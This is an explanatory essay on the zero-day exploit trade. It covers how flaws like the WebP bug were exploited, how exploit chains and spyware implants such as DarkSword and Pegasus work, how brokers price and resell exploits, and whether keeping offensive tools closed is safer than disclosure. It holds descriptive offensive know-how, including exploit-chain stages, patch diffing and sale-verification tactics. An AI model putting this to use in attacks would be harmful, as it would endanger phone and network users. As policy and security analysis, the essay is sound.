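# Zero-day brokers, state stockpiles and commercial spyware: was closed offensive capability safer than public tools?

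## Software flaws, exploits and who holds them

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its maker did not intend. The maker is the company or project that writes and repairs the software. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw, and a patch is a corrected version that users have to install. A flaw is called a zero-day while the maker does not know about it, because the maker has had zero days to fix it and no patch exists.

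Exploited software vulnerabilities overtook stolen credentials as the most common way into a network in the 2026 edition of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, for the first time in the study's 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Some of the code attackers use is free for anyone to download, and some belongs to governments and the companies that supply them, which try to keep it to themselves.

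### The life of one flaw

WebP is an image format that dates from 2010. Browsers, chat programs and operating systems mostly read it with the same free library, libwebp. When given a certain kind of malformed image, the library wrote data past the end of the memory it had set aside. An attacker who controls that data can, with a good deal of further work, make the device run their own instructions. Veracode's *Resolving Webp Zero-day Vulnerability CVE-2023-4863* traces the flaw to a change in how version 0.5.0 of the library, from December 2015, handled one type of compression.

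No one reported the mistake for more than seven years, although Google had long run automated tests that fed the library huge numbers of altered files to see whether it would crash. Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, an analysis by Ben Hawkes, a former head of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, explains why the tests missed it. The image had to contain four valid tables of exactly the largest permitted size, then a fifth that was broken in one particular way. If a single bit was wrong, the library safely rejected the file. Hawkes suspects that the finder read the code, with more persistence than most people have. AI may be making that persistence less necessary. In May 2026 Google reported the first case of hackers using AI to discover and exploit a zero-day, which the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, took as a sign that the cost and expertise involved are collapsing.

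An attacker can't use a flaw until someone writes an exploit for it, which often takes a skilled developer a few weeks. By the late summer of 2023, NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware, had an exploit for a flaw in the WebP image format. Citizen Lab, a research laboratory at the University of Toronto, found it while checking the iPhone of an employee of a Washington-based civil society organisation (*BLASTPASS*, 2023). The malicious image arrived as a message attachment, and the phone processed it without the owner touching anything, which security researchers call a zero-click attack. The exploit worked on what was then the newest version of iOS, Apple's phone software.

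Citizen Lab told Apple at once. According to *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025), Apple reported the flaw to the WebP developers on September 6, 2023 and sent its own fix to iPhones the next day. Google released a fix for its Chrome browser on September 12. The flaw was then no longer a zero-day, but the exploit still worked on every device that ran the old code.

A patch has no effect until it replaces the faulty code, and a popular library is copied into many programs. Each of those programs needs an update from its own maker, which users must then install. Eleven days after the WebP developers confirmed the problem, CyberInsider found that Microsoft Teams, Slack, Skype, Discord and LibreOffice all still contained the vulnerable version. Beer later obtained crash records from iPhones that attackers had targeted through the same flaw in November 2023, two months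 after Apple's fix.

Attackers can also use a patch to locate the flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Hawkes found the WebP fix in the library's public records, and he and a collaborator needed about three full working days to produce an image that triggered the flaw. Taking over a phone takes much more than triggering a flaw. Software makers sometimes withhold technical details, hoping to slow attackers down. Hawkes thinks this mostly helps attackers, because they have the motive and staff to work out the details, and few defenders do.

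The patch delay, the time between a patch's release and its installation, is long and has recently grown in large organisations. CyberScoop reported that Verizon's researchers found a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use, which ought to be fixed first. The more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's study fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws in that catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. They also had more of these flaws to fix, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean they put in less effort.

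Phones are easier to update than company networks, but in March 2026 about a quarter of active iPhones and iPads were still running software versions with known, serious flaws, according to Apple figures cited by Android Authority. That is hundreds of millions of devices. Owners put off updating because of worries about speed and battery life, a lack of storage, and specialised apps that stop working, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Issues Rare Patch*.

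### Exploit chains and implants

The WebP flaw alone would not have given NSO's customers access to the whole phone. Modern phones run each program in a confined space called a sandbox, so that a flaw in the code that displays pictures does not expose stored passwords. Attackers therefore combine several exploits into a chain, each giving them access to more of the phone.

DarkSword, an iPhone exploit chain analysed in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), is a well-documented example. It starts when the victim opens a web page. In Saudi Arabia the page imitated a Snapchat site, and in Ukraine the attackers had altered genuine Ukrainian websites. A flaw in the browser gives the attacker a foothold in the process that displays the page, and a second flaw defeats a check meant to stop tampering with a running program. A third gives access to the process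 that draws graphics, which is somewhat less restricted. The fourth gives access to a system service with wider permissions, and the fifth to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else.

The chain then loads an implant, the program that does the spying. Google found three different implants used with DarkSword. One, which Google named GHOSTBLADE, copies messages from iMessage, WhatsApp and Telegram, call logs, saved passwords, location history, notes, health records and cryptocurrency wallets, and sends them to the attacker's server. It does not run continuously. Another, GHOSTKNIFE, can also take screenshots and record through the microphone. Both delete crash reports that might reveal the intrusion. Encrypted messaging offers little protection because the implant reads messages on the phone itself, where they are decrypted for the owner to read.

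An exploit chain needs every one of its flaws to work, so patching one can protect a phone against the whole chain. DarkSword's developers got around this with a second browser flaw. The first worked on versions before iOS 18.6, which fixed it, and the second worked on iOS 18.6 and 18.7. DarkSword therefore used six flaws in total, though any single attack needed only five. The older browser flaw was still being used in November 2025, months after its patch, against people who had not updated. Google classes only three of the six as zero-days when DarkSword used them. Apple fixed the last of them in iOS 26.3.

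Better defences have made such chains longer. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-days, counted 15 in mobile operating systems in 2025, up from 9 in 2024, and attributed part of the rise to chains of three or more flaws. But length also depends on what the attacker wants. On Samsung phones, one flaw in an image-reading component was enough to reach all of the owner's photos and videos.

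### What the finder of a flaw can do

Software makers look for flaws in their own products, but they have "no monopoly" on finding them, according to CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports of flaws between finders and makers for decades. An outsider who finds a flaw can tell the maker, publish it, sell it or keep it.

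CERT/CC recommends telling the maker about a flaw privately and publishing only once a patch is ready or a deadline has passed. It considers this a reasonable balance between publishing everything at once and never publishing. Users get a fix before most attackers get the details. This approach depends on the maker listening, and some threaten to sue. For those cases, CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests going through a neutral coordinator or reporting anonymously. Someone must also have time to read the report. Many makers pay rewards, called bounties, for reports, but some bounty programmes shut in 2026 because they could not keep up. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* names the programmes of cURL, a data-transfer tool built into a vast number of products, and of the Internet Bug Bounty, which covered shared open-source code.

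Publishing a flaw straight away gives defenders and attackers the same information on the same day. Defenders can switch off the faulty feature or watch for attacks, and the software's maker comes under pressure to act, but every user is exposed until it does.

The finder can also sell to a government or to an exploit broker, a firm that buys exploits and resells them, usually to governments. Researchers without government contacts tend to need a middleman, and middlemen sell to other middlemen. "You don't necessarily know who will end up using your zero day," Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council said on a Lawfare podcast.

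Keeping a flaw means telling nobody and perhaps using it. Companies that test their clients' defences do this, and so do criminals and intelligence agencies. Deciding whether to keep a flaw is awkward for a government, because the flaw that opens a foreign official's phone is also present in its own officials' phones. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a talk based on research at the RAND Corporation, Ablon said a government has to weigh defence, intelligence and police work, commercial interests, and relations with allies. The United States has a formal procedure for this decision, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

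### Who holds them

Governments are the central holders, since much of the trade exists to supply them. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) describes zero-days as a strategic resource in the rivalry between the United States and China. A government's stockpile is the set of zero-days it knows of and keeps for its own operations. Many states buy their tools on the open market, and the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* gives limited in-house capacity as one reason. Brokers sell them exploits, while spyware companies sell a finished product that includes the exploit chain, the implant and the software to operate it.

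Google's review counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. It defined a zero-day, slightly differently from the usual sense, as a flaw exploited before a patch was public. The researchers identified the likely user of 42 of them. Spyware companies and their customers accounted for 18 and state espionage groups for 15, according to Decipher's *Google* (2026), and Charrier and colleagues attributed the remaining nine to financially motivated criminals. It was the first year in which more zero-days were attributed to spyware companies than to state espionage groups.

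These figures cover only detected attacks, and leave out more than half of those because nobody has identified a suspect. They also omit zero-days that governments have never used or have used without detection, and brokers, who pass exploits on rather than use them.

Product makers also hold flaws temporarily, because they know about a reported flaw before their customers do, at least until they release a patch. Some say little even after that. SonicWall, which sells devices for remote access to company networks, fixed a flaw in March 2024 without announcing it. In late 2025, Google's researchers obtained an exploit chain that still used that flaw.

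Public attack tools are offensive software that anyone can download. Most began as aids for security testers, who have permission to break into a client's network to show where it is weak. Metasploit is a free collection of ready-made exploits, mostly for flaws that already have patches, and the software to launch them. Mimikatz extracts passwords and other login secrets from the memory of a Windows computer that its user has already broken into. Cobalt Strike lets an operator control computers after a break-in and spread to others. It fits the category less neatly because it is a commercial product sold to vetted customers, but pirated copies have circulated among criminals for years. None of the three depends on zero-days. They rely on late patching, weak passwords and careless configuration, which are all common.

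Attackers mix secret and public tools. The SonicWall chain combined two flaws that already had patches, a zero-day, and a component produced with ysoserial, a well-known free testing tool. The damage from an attack therefore can't always be attributed wholly to secret tools or wholly to public ones. But the toolmakers did choose who could get their tools. Some released them to everyone, including defenders, while others restricted them to chosen holders and relied on secrecy to limit the harm. The question is whether the closed approach did less harm.

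## What "closed" means, and the argument that closed is safer

A closed capability is an offensive tool, exploit or model that its holder restricts to chosen users. An intelligence agency that tells nobody about a zero-day has a closed capability, and so does a company that licenses break-in software to every security firm it has checked. Such cases differ in five properties, and people who call closed tools safe often have only one of them in mind.

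### Five properties that vary

The flaw may be secret, as a zero-day is, but many closed tools manage without one, including Cobalt Strike.

One party or several may hold a closed exploit. In July 2015 a hacker broke into Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, and its emails became public. In *Hacking Team*, Tsyrklevich (2015) used them to reconstruct the company's purchases. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale as for a non-exclusive one, which suggests he often resold the non-exclusive ones. A buyer who paid the lower price got a secret flaw but couldn't control who else got it.

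A buyer may receive the tool itself or only the ability to use it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) draws this distinction for AI systems and compares use without possession to a keycard that opens certain rooms. People who receive software can copy it, alter it and pass it on, whereas those who only send requests to the supplier's server have nothing to copy. The supplier can also monitor their requests. Exploit brokers usually hand over the code, but most NSO Group customers never see the exploits, according to Vice. They enter a phone number and NSO's system carries out the attack.

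A seller may screen its buyers, but this doesn't screen the buyers' own customers. Netragard, an American exploit broker, claimed to serve only buyers in the United States. Tsyrklevich found that it knowingly supplied Hacking Team through an American intermediary, and Hacking Team sold to governments in many countries.

Finally, the supplier may be able to withdraw access. Hacking Team could do so without its customers' knowledge. The technology site Motherboard reported that the company marked each customer's copy of the spyware with a unique code and had a script that could shut down the server where a customer collected its data, at least until someone restarted it. Hacking Team's chief executive denied having a back door into customers' systems. Shutting down a server can interrupt a spying operation, but it can't take back exploit code the customer has already copied.

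### Hard cases

Suppose a broker sells the same exploit to three governments. The exploit is still closed, because the broker chose the buyers and the flaw is still secret. But three organisations now hold it, and any of them can lose it. If one uses it carelessly and the target's phone reaches a forensic laboratory, the phone's maker patches the flaw and all three lose their access, so an argument that depends on a single careful holder doesn't apply here.

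Pirated Cobalt Strike is harder to classify, because the licensed version is closed but theft has made the cracked version, in practice, a public tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *Number of Unauthorized Cobalt Strike Copies Plummets 80%* recounts how attackers stole older versions and distributed cracked copies. Criminals used such copies to spread ransomware. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) announced technical and legal action against the cracked copies, taken with Fortra, which makes Cobalt Strike, and a health-sector security group. By Fortra's count, the number of unauthorised copies in circulation fell by 80% over two years, but seizing a criminal's server doesn't delete the copies that other criminals have saved.

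When spyware runs partly on the seller's servers, it can be unclear who is using it. NSO has long maintained that only its government clients operate Pegasus. In a lawsuit over attacks on 1,400 WhatsApp users, one of its executives testified that the company had "set up and controlled all the server infrastructure" that implanted the spyware and delivered the stolen data, according to court filings quoted in The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*. NSO stood by its earlier statements and said its employees had no access to the intelligence gathered.

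A seller can also keep access to spyware whose data is stored in the customer's country. Predator, made by NSO's competitor Intellexa, stores its data this way. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) describes a leaked training video from mid-2023 in which an Intellexa instructor logs into a customer's live system with an ordinary remote-desktop program that lists at least ten customers. NSO's and Intellexa's products are both closed, and the sellers seem to have had more control over them than they admitted. That control helps a seller cut off a customer who abuses the product, and it also makes the seller's denials of responsibility less credible.

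A secret exploit stops being closed when someone posts it online. The Hacking Team leak exposed seven zero-days, and criminals' off-the-shelf attack software soon used them, according to eWeek's *Hacking Team Leak Could Lead to Policies Curtailing Security Research*. The later attacks still belong on the closed side of the comparison, because they followed from a decision to keep the flaws secret from the software's makers and a failure to guard the exploits. If every leaked tool counted as public from the moment of its leak, harm from leaks would never count against closed tools.

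### The argument in four premises

The argument that closed capability is safer needs four things to be true.

Exclusivity is the premise that others will not find the same flaw. If a rival or a criminal gang already has it, the holder's silence protects nobody from them. Frequent rediscovery would refute the premise. Evidence of this would include the same flaw turning up in attacks by two unconnected groups, or makers repeatedly receiving independent reports of flaws that a government held. How long a flaw is kept matters as much as the yearly rate of rediscovery. If each flaw had a 10% chance of rediscovery per year (a made-up figure), a flaw kept for five years would have a 41% chance of being rediscovered in that time.

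Containment is the premise that the capability will not get out. Thefts, insider leaks, pirated copies and the recovery of exploits from victims' devices all count against it. Recovery is often good for the public, since researchers like those at Citizen Lab report what they find to the maker of the vulnerable product. Peter Swire, an American law professor, later advised intelligence agencies to plan for when their secrets leak rather than whether they will, according to Alston Privacy's summary of his paper. If he is right, containment is a matter of how long a secret lasts and how much damage follows. An exploit leak is much less serious once the vulnerability has been patched.

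Restraint is the premise that the holders will use the capability narrowly and lawfully. Use must be narrow as well as lawful because a government can write laws that let it spy on its critics. Evidence of approved customers attacking journalists, lawyers or opposition politicians would count against this premise, especially if the seller knew and kept supplying them. A handful of abuses among thousands of legitimate investigations would be weaker evidence than a steady pattern, but the total number of uses is normally secret. Sellers of exploits also can't do much once they have handed over the code. Adriel Desautels, the head of Netragard, told Motherboard that brokers can't really control what people do with exploits.

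The last premise is that leaving the flaw unpatched does the public less harm than the secrecy does good. Someone trying to refute it would look for attacks by other parties that an earlier patch would have prevented, and weigh them against the terrorists caught or the foreign secrets learned. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because, although the attacks are at least partly visible, the gains mostly stay classified.

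These premises are linked. Keeping quiet about a flaw does more harm each time exclusivity or containment fails, because more attackers can then use the unfixed flaw. Restraint can fail even when exclusivity and containment hold. A government might be the only holder of an exploit, never lose it, and use it only against dissidents.

### Safer than what?

"Closed is safer" means different things depending on the alternative. Someone with a working exploit could publish it or report the flaw privately to the maker instead of keeping it. Many tools could also have never been built.

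Closed tools start with an obvious advantage over public ones because fewer people have them. SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* reports that in December 2025 attackers used published exploit code for React2Shell, a flaw in software behind many websites, against more than 50 organisations within hours. Richard Bejtlich argues in *Security community tools help intruders* that public tools spare attackers the cost of development and raise costs for defenders. Closed tools keep their advantage even if exclusivity and containment are imperfect, since a tool with five holders is still available to fewer people than a public one.

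There is also systematic evidence from *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, which compared attacks on flaws that their finders disclosed to everyone at once with attacks on flaws that went through limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and further, and raised the risk of a first attack. But limited disclosure normally means telling the maker or a coordinator first, so this result supports reporting a flaw quietly and isn't evidence for never reporting it.

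Closed tools compare much less favorably with private reporting than with publication. After Citizen Lab reported the WebP exploit, Apple sent a fix to iPhones within days. Even if exclusivity and containment held perfectly, keeping the flaw secret would protect the public from other attackers only about as well as patching it. Any advantage would have to come from what the holder did with the flaw, and any failure of exclusivity or containment would reduce that advantage. A closed exploit can therefore easily be safer than a published one but more dangerous than one reported privately.

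The advantage of reporting does shrink when software makers ignore reports or users don't install patches. In *Debating Full Disclosure*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that the details of flaws should be made public because software companies will not spend time and money fixing flaws that stay secret.

Toropov's career suggests that researchers do face this choice between selling flaws and reporting them. He had reported dozens of flaws through reward programmes since 2011. He reported far fewer towards the end of 2013, around the time he began selling to Hacking Team, and Tsyrklevich thinks the two may be connected.

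When a buyer's money brings a tool into existence, the relevant alternative is never building it. In 2014 Hacking Team went to a conference in Singapore to recruit developers and met Eugene Ching, who had a promising demonstration of an attack on Windows. He founded a company, took a one-year contract worth about $60,000, and by April 2015 had turned the demonstration into a working exploit. Defenders of such work can reply that another buyer would have hired him. They may be right, but this is a guess about other buyers, and it is hard to reconcile with a claim of exclusivity. Private reporting isn't an option for an implant like Predator's, because there is no flaw in it for a maker to fix, so the choice was whether to build it and whom to give it to.

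### Swire's model of disclosure

Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime poster said that loose lips sink ships. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) examines when each is right. Its answer depends on how much disclosure helps attackers by telling them something they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders by showing them what to fix. Each effect can be small or large, which gives four cases.

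| | Small help to defenders | Large help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Small help to attackers** | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Open source: disclose |
| **Large help to attackers** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: a trade-off |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but anyone who survives can warn the others. Hiding is therefore weak when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell each other what they learned. All three are true of mass-market software, which attackers can buy and probe at home as often as they like.

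Swire was mostly thinking of defenders who hide how their own systems work. A government that keeps a zero-day is hiding a weakness in other people's systems, including those of its own citizens. The two effects still apply, but the matrix doesn't include what the government gains by using the flaw, so that gain has to be added. The party that estimates the value of secrecy usually also benefits from it, and Swire warned that government agencies, which face no market test, have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society.

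Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, break the two effects down further. Disclosure matters less if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, and it most helps attackers who can use a flaw but lack the skill to find it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. They conclude that there is a reasonable case for disclosing software flaws once the maker has had time to prepare a patch, because patches are often quick to write and easy to distribute. They are too optimistic about distribution, at least for large organisations, which are slow to install patches. They also caution against assuming that the same conclusion holds for AI research.

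This argument requires estimates that are hard to make. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the security specialist Adam Shostack objected that what attackers learn is harder to judge than Swire allowed, and that it is hard to see how well knowledge circulates underground. Swire agreed that what attackers learn is often hard to estimate.

One of Toropov's exploits illustrates the model. On January 2, 2014, Hacking Team paid him $40,000 for a non-exclusive exploit that worked on both Windows and Mac computers. It targeted Flash, an Adobe plug-in that browsers used for video and animation. If Toropov had published the exploit that day, attackers everywhere would have gained a working method and Adobe would have learned what to fix. Both effects would have been large, so the exploit belongs in the information-sharing cell. A private report to Adobe would have kept most of the benefit to defenders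 and helped attackers much less, at least until they could study the patch.

The flaw stayed unpatched for eighteen months, and apparently nobody beyond Toropov's customers knew about it. Adobe fixed a very similar flaw in April 2015, and Hacking Team had feared that the fix would expose this one, but Adobe missed it. Still, we know only that nobody told Adobe about the flaw, and Toropov was free to sell the exploit to others. Exploits also didn't always last that long. Another Flash exploit that he sold to Hacking Team in April 2015 was made useless by a patch in less than a month.

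The July 2015 leak made complete openness the best policy. Attackers could now download the exploit, so further disclosure would hardly have helped them, while defenders urgently needed every detail. Adobe had to start writing the patch after the exploit was public.

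## How zero-days are bought and sold

A zero-day is awkward to sell because it is information. Buyers want to examine it before they pay, but once they have, they may no longer need to pay. The seller still knows it after the sale and can sell it again. It can also suddenly lose its value if the product's maker releases a patch.

Most deals are secret, but two sources describe real ones from the inside. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) describes two attempts to sell exploits. Charlie Miller wrote it after working for five years at the NSA, the American electronic spying agency. Tsyrklevich went through the leaked Hacking Team emails, which cover the company's dealings with about a dozen suppliers.

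### One sale from start to finish

In October 2013 Vitaliy Toropov, the Russian freelancer, approached Hacking Team with exploits for web browsers and their plug-ins. Many established sellers dealt only with governments, and that year Hacking Team's chief executive had said that the company urgently needed new suppliers. Miller had to work harder to find a customer. In 2006, for a 10% commission, a friend's company offered his exploit for a common Linux program to several American agencies. One offered $10,000, and another agreed to $80,000 so quickly that he suspected he had asked for too little.

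The seller then has to prove that the exploit works. Hacking Team proposed flying Toropov to Milan to watch the tests, but he decided to trust the company and let it try the exploit without him for three days. This was risky because a buyer can record an attack on its own computer and reconstruct the exploit. If the demonstration takes place on the seller's machine instead, the seller may have rigged it. Even describing a flaw can reveal too much. If the seller says that it first appeared in version 3.21a of a program, the buyer can compare that version with the previous one and see what changed.

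Miller suggested a meeting where the buyer installs the software from its own discs on the seller's computer while the seller watches. The seller attacks that computer over a cable, then takes all the hardware home. This is slow and expensive, and a seller with very advanced hardware could still cheat.

Miller handed over his exploit for evaluation, and two weeks later the agency was still checking whether it worked on its version of Linux. He grew nervous and posted a hash of the exploit to a public mailing list, hidden in a bogus message. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It doesn't reveal the contents, but anyone who later sees the file can check that the two match. Miller could prove that he had the exploit on that date, but he couldn't stop the agency from using it without paying. His remaining threat was to publish the flaw, which would have made it worthless to both sides.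 He settled for $50,000, to be paid whether or not the exploit worked on the agency's system.

Toropov got $45,000 for an exploit for Flash on Windows and Mac computers. Hacking Team agreed to pay $20,000 first, then $15,000 and $10,000 in the following two months, provided that Adobe had not patched the flaw. Netragard, the American broker, used similar terms. Its customers paid for exploits costing more than $40,000 in three instalments, and owed less if a patch arrived before the last one. Instalments give the seller a reason to keep the flaw secret, because a careless second customer could expose it and cost the seller the remaining payments. That reason ends with the final payment. Toropov's flaw stayed unpatched for about a year and a half, and for most of that time he had no more payments from Hacking Team to lose if someone exposed it.

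Exclusivity is harder to secure. Toropov sold this exploit non-exclusively, and charged three times as much for exclusive sales. Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, an American broker, set a smaller premium, asking $105,000 for exclusive use of a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for non-exclusive use. A buyer who pays for exclusivity can't easily check that the seller keeps the promise. If the same flaw turns up in someone else's attack, the seller may have sold it twice, or another researcher may have found it independently. Dave Aitel, whose company Immunity bought flaws, said of such purchases: "Sometimes we get burnt, sometimes not."

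In April 2014 an exploit called CANDLESTICK-BARNES appeared in Netragard's catalogue, with a description identical to the one Toropov had given Hacking Team for his Flash exploits. Tsyrklevich thinks Toropov was probably selling through Netragard too. Toropov's contract with Hacking Team allowed this, but it meant Hacking Team couldn't know how many others had the exploit.

Sellers may also have to maintain what they sell. A software update can break an exploit even if nobody has noticed the flaw it uses, and buyers want support for new versions. When a patch broke the $39,000 Flash exploit that Hacking Team bought from Toropov in April 2015, he replaced it for free. Hacking Team also negotiated with Netragard over an Adobe Reader exploit, bringing the price down from $100,000 to $80,500, but tests showed that it failed on one version of Windows 8.1. Netragard pointed out that the specification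 had never included that version, and the developer offered to add it for another $30,000.

Even with these precautions, deals went wrong. Hacking Team appears to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit from a company called LEO Impact Security. Hacking Team's technical chief claimed that VUPEN, a larger exploit supplier, deliberately exposed its old flaws to keep the market moving. Miller's second attempt to sell an exploit failed because it took too long. In January 2007 an acquaintance found a flaw in PowerPoint, and Miller helped to look for a buyer. Offers began at $5,000. He had accepted $12,000 from a foreign security company, and was ready to send the exploit before being paid, when he learned that Microsoft had released a patch, 24 days after the discovery.

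### What the prices measure

In 2007 Miller could only estimate the fair price of an Internet Explorer flaw as between $5,000 and $250,000. More figures are public now, but they fall into three classes, which are prices for different things.

Confirmed sales are the rarest evidence of prices. In 2017 the US senator Dianne Feinstein disclosed that the FBI had paid $900,000 to get into the iPhone of a gunman who had attacked an office party in San Bernardino, California. The phone was an older model that the FBI already had. American court records show that Peter Williams, an executive at a defence contractor, stole eight exploits from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker for about $1.3 million. The Hacking Team emails aren't official records, but they document actual purchases, mostly of single exploits for $35,000 to $80,500. Anonymous lists of market prices also circulate online,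 but they are useful only when they lead to a court record.

Brokers' advertised maximums are far higher, running into the millions. They are for the most difficult products, usually a complete exploit chain that takes over a fully updated phone without any action by its owner. An exploit that needs a click, works only on some models or leaves the attacker inside a sandbox is worth much less. Brokers also pay nothing until someone delivers. Even the prices brokers quote to customers can be misleading. Vulnerabilities Brokerage International asked $150,000 for a Windows exploit and came down to $95,000, but Hacking Team apparently still didn't buy it.

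Makers' bug bounties used to be small. In 2007 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, paid $500. In late 2025 Apple raised its top reward to $2 million, and bonuses can take it above $5 million. A maker wants to fix the flaw, so for most reports it doesn't need an exploit that works every time and leaves no trace, or a flaw that stays secret for years. The finder therefore does less work after the discovery and takes less risk, which makes a lower price easier to accept.

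### Zerodium, Crowdfense and Operation Zero

Three brokers became well known for publishing what they would pay. Chaouki Bekrar, the founder of VUPEN, launched Zerodium in 2015. By 2019 it was offering up to $2.5 million for a chain of Android exploits that worked without the target clicking anything. The price list is no longer on its website, and it is unclear whether the company still buys exploits, although the Atlantic Council described it as an open marketplace in March 2026.

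Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, announced a $30 million buying programme in 2024 and offered between $5 million and $7 million for an iPhone exploit chain. There is no public sign that it has stopped buying.

In September 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero raised its top offer for iPhone and Android exploit chains from $200,000 to $20 million, and said that the end user was a country outside NATO. The United States sanctioned the company in February 2026. The sanctions bar Americans from dealing with it but can't shut it down in Russia.

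Brokers sell to different customers, so any one broker can achieve only so much by screening its buyers. Zerodium said it sold mainly to Western governments. A researcher who disliked its prices or customers could sell to another broker, and a government it turned away could buy from one.

### How resale hides the buyer

The whole market is much larger than these three. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, put the spyware trade at more than 500 entities in over 40 countries. The Atlantic Council studied what the middlemen do by holding two online discussions with experts in late 2025, interviewing people in the trade, including some middlemen, and reviewing public reports and leaked documents. The interviewees are few and anonymous, so their statements about prices are informed testimony rather than measurement.

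Brokers typically sell a single component, such as an exploit, while resellers repackage a finished product and often add training and technical support. Either can make possible a sale that the parties couldn't conduct openly. Bangladesh bans trade with Israel, but in 2018 it acquired Israeli-made surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. In 2021 it bought a product from the group behind the Predator spyware. The group's reseller, Passitora, had sold the product to another middleman, Toru Group, in the British Virgin Islands. Middlemen in Mexico wrote contracts so vague that they concealed both the Pegasus spyware and its maker.

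Exploits pass along similar chains, and each middleman has a commercial reason to hide its contacts, because customers who knew the original seller could buy directly. Netragard's contract didn't require it to identify its developers, and it barred buyers from poaching them for a year after the contract ended. Researchers who sell exploits often don't know whether their work went to one government or several, according to DeSombre Bernsen, and they can't refuse customers they don't know about.

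People in the trade told the Atlantic Council that each resale adds 10 to 15% to the price. But a former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who doesn't know the market might sell a good flaw for $100,000 and the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million. At 15% a time, it would take 15 resales to get from $100,000 to $750,000, so the markups must sometimes be much larger, or someone along the way is adding a lot of engineering work. Either way, the researcher learns little about the exploit's eventual value.

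Some brokers and resellers also sell the same exploit to several spyware companies. The experts said this is partly because nearly all the buyers want to break into iPhones and Android phones.

Middlemen limit the spread of these tools in one respect, by raising their price. The Atlantic Council found that markups put the best products out of reach of smaller states and agencies. But the buyers who cannot afford these products are not necessarily the ones most likely to abuse them.

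### The American and Chinese supply chains

DeSombre Bernsen compared how the United States and China obtain exploits, partly by interviewing about thirty people, including company founders and officials from the United States and its closest intelligence allies. Her account of China relies more on outside analysts, leaked files and published rules. She acknowledges that many of her sources were colleagues and that one is her husband, who runs a Pentagon programme to automate work on exploit chains.

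American agencies develop some exploits themselves but increasingly buy them. Large defence contractors hold most of the contracts, because they have staff with security clearances and can survive long gaps between sales. An exploit for a widely used product may take six to eighteen months of full-time work. Small firms and individuals, many of them abroad, do much of that work. Foreigners generally can't get American clearances, so their exploits reach the government through extra layers of contractors.

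The agencies value secrecy highly. Some won't tell suppliers which products they want to attack, so suppliers spend months on exploits that nobody buys. Others have bought a supplier's whole catalogue to hide which item they wanted. Some object when a supplier offers the same exploit to another part of the American government.

China relies mostly on its own hackers, and the state has made it hard for them to take their discoveries elsewhere. Since 2018 it has effectively banned them from travelling to foreign hacking contests. Flaws demonstrated at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese contest, go to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. A 2021 rule also requires companies to report flaws to the government. Buying, however, is decentralised. iSoon, a hacking contractor whose files leaked, listed more than fifty clients, including provincial and city police.

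Chinese agencies also worry less about being caught. Analysts told DeSombre Bernsen that elite teams use a zero-day first, and the government passes it to other groups once someone has discovered it. In early 2021, several Chinese groups used the same flaw to attack Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, before Microsoft released a patch. The day after the patch came out, Chinese groups began exploiting the flaw en masse.

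Neither the American nor the Chinese system does much to keep an exploit in the hands of a single user. American agencies pay for secrecy but often can't trace where an exploit came from, and DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can almost never be sure they are the only holder. The Chinese state probably knows more about the origin of its exploits, but it then increases the number of users itself. The Chinese practice looks worse for the public because it turns exploits used against a few valuable targets into tools for mass break-ins while many victims are still unprotected.

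DeSombre Bernsen recommends that the United States set up a government-sponsored broker that researchers could sell to more easily. Fewer people would then handle each exploit. But she wants the broker to secure a larger supply of exploits for American operations, which would probably also mean more flaws that makers don't hear about.

### Arguments for and against the trade

The trade pays people to find flaws in modern phones, which takes months. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees thought only a few hundred people worldwide consistently produce zero-day exploits. Most leave within ten years for less risky security work, so some of the skill that governments paid for presumably ends up in defence.

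Governments also use exploits for purposes that most people would support. In 2020 and 2021 Google's Project Zero exposed flaws that Western governments were using against terrorists, which ended several operations. An exploit also lets an agency break into one suspect's phone without making the manufacturer build a way into every phone, something American officials have sought in the past. This is a good reason to let governments hack some targets, but it doesn't show that they need a market in which the same flaw may also be sold to someone else.

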